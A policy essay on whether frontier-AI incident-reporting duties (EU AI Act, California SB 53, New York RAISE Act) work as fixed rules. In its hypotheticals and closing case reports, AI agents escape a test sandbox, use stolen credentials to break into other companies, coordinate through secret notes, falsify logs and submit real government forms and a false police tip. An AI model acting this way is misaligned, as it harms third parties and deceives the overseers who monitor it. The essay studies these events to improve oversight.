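# Mandatory Serious-Incident Reporting for Frontier AI Developers: Does It Work as a Fixed Rule?

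## What a reporting duty is, and how to judge it as a fixed rule

A serious-incident reporting duty is a legal obligation on a company to tell a public authority when something has gone badly wrong with its product or operations. Airlines and drug makers have had such duties for decades. Since 2024, lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have imposed similar duties on companies that build the most capable AI models, and members of the US Congress have proposed a federal version. It is still unclear whether lawmakers know enough to write this duty as a fixed rule, one that specifies in advance exactly what a company must do, or should instead state a goal and settle the details later.

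In its simplest form, a reporting duty begins with an event that the law covers, called the trigger. For example, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools, largely on its own) might copy passwords it had no permission to use. Once somebody at the developer recognises that the law covers the event, the developer has a limited time, called the reporting clock, to send a report to the authority that the law names. Officials there may then open an investigation, warn other companies or file the report without acting on it.

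Reporting can fail early if a company does not recognise that an incident has happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failures in generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, raised 38.3 per cent of the incidents. Cloud service failures are less serious than a model escaping control, but in either case a company cannot report an incident that nobody there has noticed.

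Governments want these reports because tests before release miss problems such as behaviour that emerges only in use, attacks by outsiders and uses that nobody planned for. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, argues that no safety policy prevents every bad outcome, so a government needs a way to learn about harm after release. It adds that agencies could act on much of what they learn under their existing powers, and that a review of those powers would show where new ones are needed.

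Who has to report depends on what counts as a frontier model. Bommasani and colleagues define frontier models as the most capable foundation models, which are general-purpose models that require large amounts of data and computing power to build and can support many different applications. Their examples from March 2025 include Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have long since surpassed. Statutes need a criterion that companies can measure, so they rely mainly on the computing power used in training, though that measure becomes outdated. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a large international group led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, defines the frontier by capability alone, with no computing threshold. That definition will not go out of date, but a company could hardly tell from it whether a reporting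 duty applies to its newest model.

"Incident" is harder to define. Suppose an AI agent gets into a hospital's network and deletes patient records, and a patient is harmed as a result. That is a harm event. If an engineer cuts the agent off before it deletes anything, it is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts both. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, counts only harm that has occurred. In 2024 the OECD still called "AI incident" an "emerging term", and Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU, California and New York laws do not define "incident" on its own. The laws use narrower terms, "serious incident" in the EU and "critical safety incident" in the two states, each with its own list of events.

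### Rules and principles

*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) illustrates how hard it is to decide how exact a rule should be. Suppose a regulator wants airline pilots to retire once the risk of letting them fly outweighs the cost of replacing them. The regulator could forbid anyone to fly a commercial airplane after their sixtieth birthday. It could forbid anyone to fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident. Or it could publish tables of age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and other factors, listing every combination that disqualifies a pilot.

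The birthday rule is easy to understand, but it grounds many pilots who should go on flying. The "unreasonable risk" version stays close to the regulator's purpose, but two honest officials may apply it differently to the same pilot. The tables may separate risky pilots from safe ones rather well, but a pilot needs real effort to work out where he stands. Diver named three qualities of a rule: transparency (the words have one accepted meaning), accessibility (people can apply the rule without great effort) and congruence (following the rule produces the result the lawmaker wanted). Improving one of them usually worsens another. For example, a drafter who adds an exception for healthy sixty-year-olds then has to settle who counts as healthy.

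Diver's solution was to compare costs. A drafter should ask how many people will comply, how often the rule will catch the wrong cases or miss the right ones, and what it costs to agree on the text and to apply it. The answer differs from rule to rule, but he expected very transparent rules where people can easily hide an offence, such as the unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals or overfishing. Keeping quiet about an incident surely belongs on that list. He also observed that rules defining an offence tend to be exact while rules setting the punishment stay loose, because far fewer officials apply the punishment rules and the right penalty varies so much between cases. That is a good reason to judge a reporting duty part by part, since a precise trigger for reporting can be combined with a flexible penalty.

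Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. A rule gets its content before people act, while a standard, which others call a principle, gets its content afterwards, when a court or an agency judges what somebody did. Rules therefore take more work to write, and standards take more work to interpret and apply each time, so a rule is more worthwhile when the same question comes up often. Developers have to decide whether an event is reportable much more often than they have to file a report, because any alarming log entry can raise the question, and the people on duty need an answer that night. A fixed rule for AI incidents can therefore be worthwhile even though few companies build frontier models and grave failures may be rare. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a command when they can easily find out what it requires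 before they act, which again favours a rule. He treats a command's complexity as separate from the timing of its content, so choosing a rule does not settle how long the list of reportable events should be.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies this debate to frontier AI. It places requirements on a spectrum from principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", to rules that prescribe a particular test or training method. It recommends starting near the principle end and adding rules as practice matures. It also recommends that regulators and independent third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and that regulators urgently build their own expertise.

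Schuett and colleagues give several reasons for starting with principles and adding detailed rules later. The risks are poorly understood and keep changing. Safety practices are young, and most of the expertise sits inside the companies, so a legislator who wrote detailed requirements now would probably prescribe the wrong thing or something soon obsolete. Detailed rules also encourage companies to tick boxes or look for loopholes, and Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal as an example. They acknowledge that principles have drawbacks too. Companies are less certain what the law requires, regulators have to spend more on enforcement, and some of the responsibility for getting things right shifts to the companies being regulated.

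Regulation does not always start with broad principles and become more specific. Schuett and colleagues write that US nuclear regulators began with specific requirements for power plants and moved towards principles from the 1990s on, after it became clear that the requirements could not prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island and that the industry found them too burdensome. A rule adopted too early can be ineffective and expensive, and can take decades to undo.

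### Five tests for a fixed rule

Scholars and regulators have no agreed checklist for deciding when a measure is ready to become a fixed rule. The five codification criteria below combine Diver's costs, Kaplow's account of when rules are worthwhile, and the questions Schuett and colleagues ask about each requirement, such as how well people understand the risk and how often the text will need updating. Another author could reasonably draw up a different list.

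A rule needs a clear trigger, meaning that the people it binds can tell from facts they have whether it applies to them now. A school has a clear trigger if it phones parents when a child's temperature passes 38 degrees. If it phones when a child "seems unwell", it will phone some parents too often and others not at all. A clear trigger combines what Diver calls transparency and accessibility. He suggested measuring transparency by giving invented cases to a sample of the rule's audience and counting how often their answers agree. He thought such experiments expensive, but they need not be for a law that binds a handful of companies.

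A rule is checkable if someone outside the company can find out whether the company complied. A food inspector can measure the temperature of a restaurant's fridge today, but she can't easily find out whether the fridge broke down last Tuesday and the cook left it out of the log. Schuett and colleagues count easier verification among the main advantages of rules. Reporting duties have this advantage only in part, because an authority can check whether a report it received was late but has nothing to check if the company never sent one.

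A fixed rule should also be judged by the evidence that it reduces risk. Generations of parents made children wait half an hour after lunch before swimming. The rule was clear and any adult on the beach could enforce it, but there was very little evidence that it saved anyone from drowning. For any specific requirement, Schuett and colleagues ask whether the required behaviour would reduce the risk, and where the answer is unclear they would often prefer a principle.

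Stability is how long a rule's wording stays right. A fine fixed at a set amount loses value every year with inflation, even though the text hasn't changed. Diver warned that amending a rule takes effort and that society bears the losses from a bad rule until it is amended. Schuett and colleagues conclude that whoever can update a requirement most easily should write its details, and that is seldom the legislature.

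A rule is low-regret if little is lost when the lawmaker turns out to be wrong. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the dilemma governments face. If they act early on AI, they may entrench ineffective policies, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. According to Bommasani and colleagues, early choices about a technology's governance tend to shape later ones, which makes the dilemma more pressing. A measure that does little harm if it proves mistaken and is easy to withdraw eases the dilemma considerably.

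### Why reporting looks easy, and why that needs testing

Among the measures that governments are considering for frontier AI, incident reporting looks like the best candidate for a fixed rule. A law that required a particular method of training or testing would lock in today's engineering, but a reporting duty prescribes no safety technique. The case for starting with principles rests largely on the belief that developers know better than officials how to make a model safe, and officials do not need that knowledge to require reports. Reporting also gives officials more information, the lack of which is one reason they are so cautious. Singer and colleagues likewise explain that SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, is meant to generate evidence about risks on which later policy can build.

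Schuett and colleagues reach a similar view. They sorted nine safety practices by how specific the law should be about each. They would keep requirements on model evaluations rather abstract, because the science is young and developers know best how to elicit their own models' full abilities. They think requirements to share information, including reports on safety and security incidents, should "likely be quite specific", because governments know fairly well what categories of information to ask for, companies have reasons to hold information back, and collecting information is ordinary work for a regulator.

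That argument has some merit, but part of its support comes from model cards, the established practice that Schuett and colleagues cite, in which developers describe a model's properties on publication. A company chooses when to write a model card and knows the subject well, whereas an incident report concerns an unplanned event that engineers may only partly understand and that may embarrass the company or expose it to lawsuits. The claim that the categories are clear has also held up poorly for incidents. Two years later, Sidhu and colleagues found that definitions differ across laws and databases. They also listed basic questions that remain unanswered, including where a near miss ends and a realised incident begins, whether a recurring failure is one incident or several, and how to count harm spread thinly across many people.

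A reporting duty also depends more on technical practice than it appears to, because a developer can only report what its monitoring detects. Sidhu and colleagues identify the absence of standardised monitoring and reporting requirements as a significant gap. If a law requires companies to report the incidents they detect but sets no standard for monitoring, a careless company will have less to report than a careful one. Lawmakers can require monitoring as well, but they would then be prescribing safety practice, and the objections to early rules would apply again.

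AI also has little experience with incident reporting. The World Internet Conference group assessed the readiness of 24 countries using information public by the end of August 2026, and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The sample is small, and the group warns against using it as a ranking. Even so, on these figures it is hard to call incident reporting an established practice in AI, as it may be in other industries.

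Diver gives another reason for doubt. A large body whose members disagree, such as a legislature, finds it easier to settle on vague words than on exact ones, because each side can read its own view into them. A statute can therefore look like a fixed rule, with a list, a deadline and a named authority, even though a phrase in the list works as a principle.

### The laws and bills

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, its term for the most capable models with the widest potential effects, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them. Article 73 of the Act sets a separate duty, often confused with this one, for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select staff. In California, frontier developers report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), or to another appropriate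 authority if an incident puts lives in immediate danger. New York's legislature first tied its RAISE Act to much larger harms, then amended it to use California's definition of a critical safety incident. The law has not yet taken effect; *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026) gives the date as 1 January 2027. Singer and colleagues note that Illinois has also adopted a framework similar to California's.

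The FRONTIER Act, which representatives introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, would require companies that train frontier models to report safety incidents, disclose facts about those models, plan for severe risks and let independent organisations check their work. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Representative Jay Obernolte, who leads the wider package of AI bills, hoped for a hearing in November. According to the office of his co-author Lori Trahan, the bill would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. A federal rule with different wording could therefore replace state rules that companies have only just begun to follow.

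| Law or bill | Place | Who must report | To whom | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act (general-purpose models) | European Union | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office | Since 2 August 2025 |
| SB 53 | California | Frontier developers | Cal OES | Since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York | Developers of frontier models | New York State, with an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |
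| FRONTIER Act (bill) | United States | Companies that train frontier models | Nobody while it remains a bill | No; in a House committee as of 17 September 2026 |

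## Which events the laws require developers to report

Whether a developer must report an event depends on the legal definition, which differs between the EU and California. The EU lists kinds of harm, and any event involving an AI system that leads to one of them counts. California lists four kinds of event, three of which count only once harm has occurred.

### The EU's definition

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four harms: a death or serious harm to someone's health; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid; a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. The article sets no minimum number of victims, so one death is enough.

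Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm act legal that quotes the article. The words "keep track of" oblige a company to look for incidents, which partly answers the worry that a careless developer will have less to report than a careful one. However, the article sets no standard for how hard the company must look.

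The Act does not explain "serious". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) does, but only for the separate duty on high-risk systems, and it expressly excludes general-purpose models. The draft was open to comment until 7 November 2025. Both duties rely on the same definition, however, so the draft is still a fair indication of how officials interpret it.

On that reading, the threshold for serious harm to health is fairly low. A hospital stay counts, as does a temporary impairment of a bodily function or a psychological illness that keeps somebody from everyday activities. Property damage is serious if the item can no longer serve its purpose and the damage exceeds 5 per cent of the purchase price. A wrecked delivery van would meet both conditions, though the Commission also wants assessors to consider the scale and monetary value of the harm. A disruption of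 infrastructure is irreversible if, for example, the operator has to rebuild physical plant or permanently loses essential records.

The item on fundamental rights lacks the word "serious". Read literally, it would count the unlawful rejection of a single job applicant as a serious incident. The European Commission therefore reads it narrowly and would require reports only of infringements that interfere significantly and on a large scale with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. One of its examples is a recruitment tool that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.

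### Harm from a system, duty on the model's provider

Article 3(49) concerns AI systems, while Article 55 binds companies that provide models. A model is the trained network, and a system is the product built around it, including its instructions, databases, filters and user interface. One company may make both, as when a developer runs its own chatbot, but thousands of products run on models that another company trained.

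Suppose an insurer's claims assistant, built on a frontier model, wrongly refuses to pay for urgent operations. The fault may lie in the model, the insurer's instructions or an out-of-date database. The developer will often see only the requests that reached its servers, and nothing if the insurer runs the model on its own machines. It therefore has to learn that something went wrong in another company's product, then work out whether its model contributed.

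The Code of Practice covers serious incidents in Commitment 9 of its safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online as *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter applies to models, not systems, but under Commitment 9 the link to the harm is the "involvement" of a signatory's model. Signatories promise to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell customers and users how to report incidents to them. Their own reports must describe the chain of events and eventually include a root cause analysis. Signatories must also set up their record-keeping in advance because, according to the Code, the relevant information is often scattered or overwritten by the time a company hears of an incident.

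The "involvement" standard makes the reporting duty workable for a company that sees only part of what happened. It is also broad, because a model can be involved in a harm while working exactly as its developer intended. For example, the insurer's assistant might have faithfully applied a cruel instruction.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Commitment 9 groups serious incidents by how quickly a signatory must report them. Most of the events also appear in Article 3(49), but "a serious cybersecurity breach" is new. It includes cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", which covers both theft by an outsider and a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

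On its face, this item requires no injury or damage. However, the chapter's glossary gives the AI Act's definitions priority over any competing reading, and the Act defines "serious incident". A company whose weights were quietly stolen could argue that no listed harm has followed, so it has no serious incident to report. One decent reply is that the theft may itself be serious harm to property. Another is that signatories have agreed to read their commitments in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The AI Office could settle the point with a sentence of guidance.

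The Code is also voluntary. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A developer that has not signed is bound only by Article 55 and the definition in Article 3(49), which does not list security breaches.

### California's four categories

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws, contains the definition of a critical safety incident. Any of these qualifies:

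- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

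A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on, or use of, a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things in that incident: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

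These conditions can exclude events that meet the casualty or damage thresholds. If a criminal directs a model step by step through a cyberattack that causes $2 billion in damage, the cyberattack item probably does not apply, because a human supervised the conduct. If a model causes mass casualties in a way that nobody could have anticipated, a lawyer could argue that the risk was not "foreseeable" and so was not a "catastrophic risk" as the statute defines it.

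Deception is the only category that requires no harm. Developers often set up tests that tempt a model to deceive them, and a duty to report every such result would punish the companies that test most. SB 53 therefore excludes deception that occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exception does not cover all testing. If a company is measuring a model's programming skill and discovers that the model has falsified its logs, the exception does not apply, because the test was not designed to elicit deception.

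The duty covers every frontier developer, including those with revenue below the $500 million threshold for SB 53's heavier obligations. The codified section, available on the legal research site Counsel Stack, requires a report to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, so the developer must decide that the event meets the legal definition before reporting it.

### How California's list became narrower

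SB 53's definition of a reportable incident changed considerably in the two months before the legislature finished with the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, sets out the draft of 8 July, which can be compared with the final statute.

| Part of the definition | Draft of 8 July 2025 | Final statute |
|---|---|---|
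| Access to or theft of weights | Reportable in every case | Reportable if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable unless a test was designed to elicit it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |
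| Casualties in a catastrophic risk | More than 100 people | More than 50 people |
| Events that count towards the total | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model carries one out without meaningful human oversight |

Only the change to the casualty figure widened coverage. According to a second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, for a hearing on 11 September, the bill's author narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". One of the listed changes restricted certain incident categories to events that "actually result in harm". The same amendments removed a requirement for independent audits and specified that a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

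The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet were the main business groups raising those concerns, and they opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. Anthropic supported the bill. The committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the September changes.

### SB 1047, New York and Illinois

California's legislature had already passed a broader definition in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties. The increase could come from a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, or a critical failure of safeguards. Because no one had to be hurt first, SB 1047 would have covered many events that SB 53 leaves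 out. It would also have required developers to estimate a change in risk for almost every report, whereas SB 53 requires such an estimate mainly for deception.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for reasons other than that definition. In the passages of his message that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, and lacked an empirical basis. SB 53's author still had good political reasons to write a much lighter bill. SB 1047 would also have required shutdown capabilities and outside audits and, for a first offence, would have penalised developers by up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training.

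New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both follow California's approach. Even before New York's amendment, the California committee thought the two states' bills defined critical incidents similarly. This similarity spares developers from analysing the same event under unrelated definitions in each state, but a gap or unclear phrase in California's text can also affect reporting in New York.

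### Which phrases two people could apply alike

Several phrases in these definitions pass the clear-trigger test. Two people who read the same hospital records will agree on whether somebody died and whether more than 50 people were injured. People will usually agree on "unauthorized access" to weights as well, because a company knows whom it has authorised and its access logs show who opened the files. The exception for evaluations is fairly clear if the company writes down the purpose of each test before running it. If it reconstructs the purpose afterwards, it can claim that any awkward result was what the test was meant to produce.

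The phrase "directly or indirectly" is clear for short chains of events. The European Commission treats an incident as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. In one of its examples, an AI system misreads a medical scan, a doctor relies on the reading and the patient is harmed. The Commission limits the test to systems used for their intended purpose or misused in reasonably foreseeable ways, and it excludes harm due to users' unexpected errors.

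These limits are much less useful for a frontier model. A scan reader has a manual that describes its purpose, but people use a general-purpose model for tax questions, love letters and medical advice. A fraudster might have a model write an email that tricks a nurse into revealing her password. If the hospital's computers then go down and a patient dies in an ambulance diverted to another town, the death would not have happened as it did without that email. But the fraudster might have written a good enough email himself, so informed people could disagree about this case for a long time.

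The EU texts lower the proof a company needs. Under Article 73, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, a provider of a high-risk system must report once it has established a causal link or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. Signatories of the Code must likewise report when they suspect a link with reasonable likelihood. A company does not have to finish its investigation before it reports, but it still has to decide how long a chain of causes to follow.

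"Serious and irreversible" seems to require knowledge of the future, since an operator may not know for weeks whether it can restore its records. The Commission says a provider should send an initial report if irreversibility is still unclear at the deadline. This is a simple fix for a vague phrase, because it tells providers what to do when they are in doubt. SB 53 lets a developer amend a report later, but it has no similar instruction for a developer that is unsure whether it must report at all.

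SB 53 needs such an instruction most for "loss of control", which it does not define. An appendix to the AI Office's Code describes this risk as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". If a model copies itself to an outside server and keeps running after its developer has tried to stop it, everyone will call that loss of control. People will disagree about an agent that uses a password without permission but stops as soon as someone tells it to. They may also disagree about an agent that keeps running for ten minutes only because the stop button is broken.

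"Materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest phrase to apply. Before reporting a deceptive model, the developer has to decide whether the episode shows a materially greater chance of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Nobody has a way to measure that chance, so two safety researchers with identical logs could reach opposite answers. The answer may also depend on what the company believed beforehand. A company that already considered its model deceptive may conclude that one more episode adds little risk, while a company that trusted its model would see a larger increase. On that reading, the company with the more dangerous model could have the weaker duty to report.

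The AI Office and Cal OES could test these definitions with Diver's proposed experiment, sending a dozen invented cases to each developer and comparing the answers. I expect the developers would agree closely on injuries and disagree widely on control and risk.

### One case under both laws

Suppose a software firm uses another company's frontier model to build a stock-keeping agent for a chain of pharmacies. A manager asks the agent to free up storage space. The agent has no permission to delete files, but it finds an administrator's password in an old document and uses it to delete the prescription records of 40,000 customers. It then writes "clean-up complete, nothing unusual" in the log that the software firm checks every morning. The backup is empty, and a week later a man with a heart condition cannot renew his tablets in time. He spends three nights in hospital and recovers.

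This is very probably a serious incident in the EU. The Commission interprets serious harm to health to include a hospital stay, and the deleted records led to the missed tablets indirectly but in few steps. If the pharmacies count as critical infrastructure, the permanent loss of patient records may also qualify. The man would have had his tablets if the agent had not deleted the records, though a lawyer for the model's developer could blame the empty backup, which was a human error. Once the developer knows that its model was involved, it should report to the AI Office. It may first hear of the case from the software firm or a local newspaper.

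It is doubtful that California's SB 53 would require a report. Nobody touched the model's weights, and one harmed patient is far below the threshold of 50. The false log entry deceived the software firm, whereas SB 53 covers deception of the frontier developer. The remaining category is loss of control causing bodily injury. The agent went beyond its permissions, but nobody had tried and failed to stop it. The category also says "causing" and, unlike the EU rule, doesn't include "indirectly", so the developer could argue that a late prescription is too remote a cause. The developer could decide either way in good faith, and I suspect most companies would not report.

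Now suppose the agent works inside the frontier developer's own offices, where it wipes some test records and writes its false entry for the developer's monitoring team. Nobody falls ill, and none of the harms in Article 3(49) has obviously occurred. In the EU, a report would therefore depend on whether the misuse of the password is a "serious cybersecurity breach" under the Code, and on whether that item can apply without a listed harm. In California, the deception category could now apply, and it requires no injury. A report there would depend on whether the episode shows materially increased catastrophic risk, the phrase people are least likely to apply consistently.

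### Why the lists are narrow

Drafters had sensible reasons to keep the lists short. The European Commission writes that without the focus on serious incidents, authorities would receive information that calls for no action or attention. Its examples of incidents and malfunctions include misclassifications and temporary downtime. If developers had to report every one of these, officials would spend so much time on minor reports that they could easily miss an important one.

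Another reason is legal certainty, since a company that can be fined for a missing report ought to know in advance which events count. The business groups made this point about SB 53's whistleblower provisions, calling for a "brightline threshold" because people in research may disagree about which actions constitute risk. They also complained that the bill would impose a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error. SB 53's author described the incidents in the bill as "carefully defined".

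The main objection to a list based on harm is that reports come late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says California's system is meant to find and mitigate potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". Yet if thieves copy a model's weights, the final text requires no report until the theft has led to an injury, a death or a catastrophe. The EU's list also requires harm before a report is due, but a single hospital stay is enough, so officials can learn of a problem before many more people are hurt. Proposals to report near misses respond to the same objection.

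A narrower list can be harder to apply. Under the July draft, a security team could have decided from its access logs whether a theft of weights was reportable. Under the final text, it also has to find out what the thieves did with the model, perhaps months later and in another country, and whether anyone was hurt. The July wording was too broad, since it would have covered an employee who opened a file without clearance. The drafters could have excluded such cases by limiting the clause to weights that leave the company. Instead they narrowed it by adding a condition that the developer may never be able to check.

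## What the definitions missed in 2026, and whether near misses can be covered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require a report, but OpenAI notified authorities in the EU. The breach was the first serious case officials could apply these definitions to, and the outcomes differed because of a few clauses.

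### The breach of Hugging Face

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives OpenAI's account. The company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking anyone so that it could accurately measure how well they could hack. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service for fetching software. They got through that service to the open internet. According to OpenAI, they then reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and entered its systems with stolen credentials, among other means.

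Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. On 16 July it published an account of more than 17,000 automated actions within a few hours. OpenAI then traced the attack to its own test and said so on 21 July.

OpenAI later gave two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, limited access to investigate. Pho (2026) summarised their findings in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. About 1,200 agents found a message board where agents left secret notes for one another, and 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

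The investigators could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and fixes worked. Outsiders therefore know a good deal about what the agents did in July but very little about what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June.

### Why California did not require a report

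Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. It clearly falls outside three of SB 53's four categories.

The model-weights category requires a death or an injury, and there is no sign that anyone tampered with OpenAI's weights. The catastrophic-risk category fits the conduct well, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but it requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The loss-of-control category also requires a death or an injury, and the breach caused neither, although most people would describe 700 agents attacking another company's servers as a loss of control.

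The deception category is much harder to dismiss, because agents that fake their own logs are plausibly deceiving their developer to evade its monitoring. SB 53's exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, although KQED reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

If the exclusion does not apply, the answer depends on whether the episode demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". One safety researcher could argue that it surely did, because hundreds of agents coordinated an attack and doctored records, while another could argue that the agents were only trying to get a better test score and the risk was no greater than before. Snow also gave his answer before METR and Redwood published their report in late August. A Cal OES spokesperson has since told Mission Local that the law "is not intended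 to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would probably have covered the breach. It counted loss of control that damaged rights in money or property, and it counted deception without requiring evidence of increased catastrophic risk. Ten months before the breach, lawmakers amended the bill to satisfy its opponents, and those amendments probably excluded the breach from the law. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes his earlier, vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered it too.

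### Why OpenAI notified the EU

The notification is mentioned in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The notification does not prove that the law required it, and the AI Act's list gives only weak grounds for thinking it did.

Nobody died or fell ill. Hugging Face is an important service for AI developers but is hard to call critical infrastructure, and the disruption was reversible. A large theft of personal data could infringe fundamental rights, though in July it was still unclear whether the agents had taken any customer data. Serious harm to property is possible, but the European Commission's draft test for it, based on 5 per cent of the purchase price, is better suited to a damaged vehicle than to a breached database.

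The Code of Practice fits much better. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it in 2025, and its list includes "a serious cybersecurity breach", which covers cyberattacks and has no minimum number of victims or amount of damage. A lawyer could still argue that the AI Act's definition takes priority and that none of the harms it covers had occurred, but a company whose agents had just broken into another firm had little to gain from that argument.

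The main difference is that the Code makes a cyberattack reportable in itself, while SB 53 does so only if the attack leads to a catastrophe. The Code is less clear about models still being tested, because the AI Act mostly regulates models already on the EU market. GovAI recommends that reporting regimes cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would remove the doubt.

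### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in three incidents across 141,006 test runs, a Claude model entered the systems of a real organisation. Each time, the model's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other.

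In the incident Anthropic considered most serious, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. They obtained credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded the target was real.

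Anthropic began its review on 23 July and notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April. For about three months, no reporting law could have produced a report, because neither the developer nor the victims knew anything had happened.

Anthropic later found a fourth intrusion, made by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of records, which the company came across while preparing material for METR.

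In October Anthropic disclosed some milder cases. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but when the copy failed to load, it submitted the real form on a State Department website (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A State Department official counted 20 visa applications, 19 in August and one in May (UA.News, *US requires AI companies to report incidents*). *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (PJ Media, 2026) dates the August batch to 2025, before SB 53 took effect. The department processed none of the applications.

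Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anderson's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* reports that on 18 July it submitted a false lead about a real murder through a police form. The site's spam filter caught it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

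Neither the forms nor the tip caused any harm listed in either law. The tip also involved Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, which a law that defines frontier models by computing power may not cover, whatever the model does.

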